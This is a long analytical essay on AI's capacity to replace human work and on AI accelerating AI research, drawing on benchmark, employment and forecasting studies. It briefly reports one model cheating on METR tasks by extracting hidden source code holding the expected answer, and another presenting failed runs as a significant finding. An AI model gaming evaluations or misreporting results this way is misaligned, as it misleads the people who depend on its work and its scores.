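This is more than the average freelancer's fee, not counting the cost of checking the results. The true cost is probably lower, since many projects finished under budget, but when few attempts succeed, each success can be expensive even if each attempt is cheap.

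### Single pieces of office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the assignments on their own work, and other experts compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

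New models don't always do better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, runs an adapted version of GDPval and rates models on the Elo scale. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a judge would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, so it may have done less work. In another test, on reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

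### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Human experts first do most of the tasks to establish how long each takes a person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the model has an even chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

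METR fits a curve to each model's results. If $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, $t$ is the time a task takes an expert, and $b$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

$$\frac{\text{chance of success}}{\text{chance of failure}} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

Suppose the horizon $h$ is 40 hours, a full work week, and $b$ is 0.85. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 8 hours, or one workday, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 11 minutes.

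*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of these tasks was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

These figures have become harder to measure. In METR's January task collection, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised the measurements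 with longer and more open-ended tasks.

METR's main collection of tasks comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In a 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and math, though models have since become much better at using computers.

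Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### Why the results differ so much

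GDPval asks for one well-specified piece of work, while the Remote Labor Index asks for everything the client ordered. A project can fail because of one bad part. Suppose it has six parts, and a model does each of them well enough 74% of the time. If the parts are independent, all six are good enough in

$$0.74^6 \approx 16\%$$

of projects. The match with Fable 5's score is a coincidence, because the two tests used different models and different work. But it shows how a system could do well on one test and badly on the other.

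The tests also cover different skills. METR's tasks mostly require code, which a program can check, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require the model to use design software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Models did not do worse on the projects that took people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that time horizons don't work for its projects.

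All three tests leave out a lot of what happens at work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and another test, and argues that even high scores would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. METR similarly compares its tasks to what a new hire or contractor could do without knowing the project. An employee of five years knows many things that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late and why the old database is still running.

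Data from inside AI companies suggest that this matters a great deal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes, by Naam's figures) and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the estimates from scores on a general capability index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, these two problems would have to explain a very large gap.

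Agents' Last Exam, a broader test from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including law, finance and manufacturing. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier.

### A research job, task by task

Epoch AI has tested how much of its own staff's work AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026) describes how one researcher gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them. In October, Epoch AI tried again with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

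This time, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report, the best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The results show which parts of a researcher's job still need a person:

| Task | How the models did | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Making a basic chart | Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try | Little; Epoch AI now partly automates this |
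| Coding and data analysis | Better than on open-ended tasks | Check and correct the results |
| Suggesting research directions | Some suggestions were promising | Turn them into experiments that someone can carry out |
| Running a pilot experiment | GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs gave no answer | Notice that the setup is wrong |
| Designing a graphic in the house style | Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, despite having many examples | Decide what to leave out |

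The failed pilot shows why reliability matters. Astra treated missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A careless reader could have published this false result, so someone who understands the experiment has to check everything, including the parts that are right.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the standards that the models met may have been the easy ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

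Another difference is that people learn on the job. A new designer whose first chart is too cluttered will get comments from colleagues and gradually learn the house style. A model can keep notes on such comments, but it was already bad at picking up the style from examples, and its weights don't change as it works.

Unlike a researcher at Epoch AI, a pharmacist needs a license and does a fair amount of physical work. A model could check a prescription for dangerous drug combinations, but the law generally makes a licensed person responsible for what the pharmacy hands out, and somebody has to give the vaccinations. A better language model would not by itself change either requirement.

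### Employment so far

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. As of the January 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. They worked with Claude in 52% of conversations and handed the task over in 45%. These figures measure where people try to use AI, which requires much less of it than replacing a worker would.

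The effects on employment have been modest. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI since late 2022. They saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Unemployment figures can miss this, because a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer may take another job or stay at university.

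AI should affect freelance work sooner than regular employment, since clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings became weaker predictors of who got hired, and hourly rate became a stronger one. So AI can make skilled workers' experience less valuable without replacing them.

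Some new work has also appeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from such findings, but this one is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's results, because demand can fall in one category and rise in another.

Companies are also starting to name AI as a reason for layoffs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026, about 0.06% of the American labor force. Some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may be cutting jobs because of AI without saying so.

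One would expect small effects if most jobs still include tasks that need a person. In May 2026, Amodei spoke about jobs that are 90% automated. He had argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, people doing the other 10% become far more productive, and that 10% can expand to keep almost everyone employed.

Whether that happens depends partly on demand. If a worker only has to do a tenth of the old job, one person can do the work of ten, and employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much or the workers find other things to do. Checking reduces the gain. Suppose that checking each automated task takes a fifth of the time it used to take to do it. The worker then needs

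$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

of the original time, so productivity rises about 3.6-fold rather than tenfold. As models become more reliable, employers can do less checking, and productivity could rise a lot even if AI takes over no new tasks.

### Robots

Machines can do much less of the world's physical work. Driving is the furthest along. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. In September, The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quoted Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run".

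A robotaxi can only drive. Industrial robots are often just as narrow, and even humanoid robots, which companies hope to use for many jobs, have mostly done simple, repetitive work. In November 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours of operation. This was paid work, but the robots were moving the same kinds of parts into the same fixture. No robot is close to reliably doing the work of a plumber, which can require finding a leak in an unfamiliar house and reaching behind the boiler without flooding the kitchen.

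### How far AI is from full substitution

Current systems are far from able to replace human labor in general. They can do many separate computer tasks as well as a professional, but they usually fail at whole projects, and there is little evidence that they can take over a varied occupation without people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, but only under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

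For office work, the most important ability that models lack is probably judging their own results, followed by retaining knowledge about a particular workplace. A model that could detect a cluttered chart or a failed experiment in its own work could often fix the problem, and its employer could stop checking everything. Trouble with professional software explains many of the failed freelance projects, but it may not last long, since OpenAI and other developers are improving computer use quickly. Perhaps half of all jobs would also require better robots. However good the models become, lawmakers, courts and insurers would still have to change the rules on legal responsibility.

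In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks but no physical work. They found that AI has so far mostly improved gradually across a broad range of these tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them.

Forecasters expect the remaining progress to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Both groups answered in April and May, before the newest models and most of the year's mathematical results.

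Both dates are also conditional on AI reaching this level this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance and chooses 2050 as the median gives only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050. But the standard is far higher than an employer needs. A company will replace an average accountant with a system that is slightly worse and much cheaper, so many people could lose their jobs long before AI beats the best professionals in every field.

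## AI that does AI research

The pace of AI research affects how soon AI could beat the best professionals in every field, and AI now does part of that research. If each improvement in AI speeds up the research further, progress could keep accelerating.

AI doesn't have to be general for the feedback to start. A program that could invent training methods, write the code and run the experiments would be enough, even if it couldn't draft a will or fold a shirt. AI research suits current models better than most jobs do because it takes place on computers and a test score often shows whether an idea helped. AI Impacts accepts that the feedback could begin well before anyone considers AI human-level in general.

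### When the feedback sustains itself

*Software efficiency* is how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates only when each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles software efficiency.

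Suppose a team of AI systems has just taken over AI research, and all the research to date equals 12 months of the team's work at its starting speed. Doubling the total takes another 12 months' worth of work, the next doubling takes 24, and the one after that takes 48. For simplicity, the team's speed changes only at the end of each doubling.

| Work in the stage, at the original speed | Time if each stage doubles efficiency twice | Time if each stage brings half a doubling |
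|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 6 months (4 times the speed) | 17 months (1.4 times) |
| 48 months | 3 months (16 times) | 24 months (2 times) |
| 96 months | 1.5 months (64 times) | 34 months (2.8 times) |

Above the threshold, the four stages take less than two years and make the software 256 times as efficient. Below it, they take more than seven years and make it four times as efficient. With exactly one doubling per stage, every stage would take 12 months. The acceleration can't go on forever, since software must have some limit, but nobody knows where it is.

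Progress can also speed up for a while below the threshold. A company that replaced 1,000 researchers with the equivalent of 100,000 would see a burst of progress, which would fade as good ideas became harder to find. So an early burst doesn't show that the feedback will sustain itself.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to work out which side of the threshold AI is on. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown in several areas of AI and computer science. If software efficiency doubles every year and effort every two years, for example, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of efficiency. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so AI that could do all AI research would probably set off accelerating progress. But computing power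 also grew during the years they studied, so some of the gains they credit to research effort may have come from bigger experiments.

### Experiments need computing power too

Critics of the feedback argument say that more AI researchers won't help much if the computing power for experiments stays the same, because a thousand researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it.

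A simple way to include this is to treat labor and computing power as equally important:

$$\text{research per month} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor}\times\text{computing power}}$$

With computing power fixed, labor must quadruple to double the pace of research. The threshold then rises from one doubling of efficiency to two, and the team that accelerated in the table would instead take 12 months for every stage. If labor and computing power substitute for each other less easily than this formula assumes, experiments become a bottleneck, and adding researchers cannot raise the pace above a certain level.

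Eth and Davidson took this objection seriously but thought developers could find ways around it. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps only if the results of small experiments hold up in full-size models, which can take months to train.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. The staff wouldn't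 be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

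Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

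A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better software. Suppose each used to supply half. If the growth of compute stays the same, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

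$$\frac{1+3}{1+1}=2$$

Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in research. By the square-root formula above, that requires labor to be four to nine times as productive. Several months of faster research have also used up some of the easier ideas, so she puts the present figure for labor at perhaps ten times. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

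The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is only mild support. Staff can easily misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends on treating labor and computing power as equally important. In July, Thomas Kwa had reached a lower figure on METR's *Notes* page. He started from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times its level before AI, and argued that coding agents alone had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A reader objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

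METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The feedback at Anthropic therefore still depends on people, but the sequences in the table are based on the assumption that it no longer does.

### A rival explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), suggests that Anthropic may simply have gotten its gains from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The industry's overall pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI, with the first reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its original pace. If this account is right, Anthropic's speed-up can be explained without feedback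 from AI doing AI research.

This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks that something other than AI helped in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the faster pace are in the redacted evidence. So far the line looks fairly straight after the change, which could fit either explanation. A new training method could produce a single change of slope. Feedback above the threshold should keep making the line steeper, but if ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep it straight. A second clear speed-up at Anthropic, without a new training method to explain it, would be much harder for nostalgebraist to account for.

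### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has also released figures on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training in reasoning. The figures cover 13 models, tested on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

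In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw gives a mundane reason for the bend. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the slow period was slower than it should have been, and the fast one partly made up for it. Averaged over the four years to November 2026, the fall would be about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the rate in the slow period.

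Mowshowitz's reading of the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) partly supports gw. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help.

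### Do feedback loops ever take over?

AI Impacts answered the feedback argument long before any of these measurements. It said that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate. A forecaster therefore needs a strong reason to expect this one to be an exception.

Chip design is a good example of what AI Impacts had in mind. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and computing has improved quickly but without runaway growth. Much of the work, such as building factories, did not speed up as computers improved. Exceptions include the feedback loop between population growth and new ideas, which transformed the world over thousands of years.

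AI Impacts named two things that would make the argument strong. One was quantitative models of the feedback that suggest very fast growth. Eth and Davidson have since provided one, but it depends on how much doubling effort improves efficiency when computing power is fixed, which nobody has measured directly. The other was a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. If METR is right about the 80%, the loop is already strong enough to change the overall pace at a leading developer, which is more than most feedback loops do. Whether it will persist is still in doubt, because the speed-up is about a year old and Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

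The reply from AI Impacts therefore no longer justifies dismissing the feedback as hypothetical, though it is still a reason to doubt forecasts that extend the acceleration for many years.

### What a faster trend shows about jumps

AI Impacts points out that feedback of this kind isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. A developer that works at double the old pace for a year ends up one year ahead of its old trend. If the pace then doubled every year, to four and then eight times the original, the lead would be four years after the second year and eleven after the third. Those eleven years of extra progress would be spread over all the models released in those three years.

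The steps measured so far are small. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a line of larger models, scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months early. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits METR's data quite well. On OpenAI's measure of loss, nine months at the new rate brought as much improvement as 5.3 years at the old one:

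$$\frac{0.156\times 0.75}{0.022}\approx 5.3\ \text{years}$$

That is a lead of about 4.6 years, built up over several models, and it would be smaller if the old rate was artificially slow.

If a company keeps its new models secret, smooth progress inside the company could look like a jump to everyone outside it. METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models, and a company that uses its best models for research has some reason to keep them to itself. But if a company released nothing for six months and then released a model ten years ahead of the old trend, its research would have had to run at 21 times the old pace during those months.

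### From AI research to other work

Faster AI research would change the rest of the economy only if the improvements helped with other work, and there is some reason to doubt that they all will. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, while the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress on the test didn't speed up.

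The kind of improvement matters too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which favors math and code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not reflect this stage of training at all.

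Better pretraining may bring gains in more subjects, because a model that predicts all kinds of text better has probably learned something about many of them. But OpenAI measured its loss on code, so we can't tell from its figures whether the models improved as much on nursing notes or building plans. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that METR is also trying to explain why the broader capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss.

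Methods that help models learn more efficiently would carry over best to other occupations, since developers could apply them even to jobs that leave few records. AI systems that do research could look for such methods and build the datasets and software each occupation needs, but they couldn't speed up everything an occupation requires. If an AI nurse needed two years of research and then two years of supervised practice in hospitals, making the research ten times as fast would cut the total from four years to 2.2.
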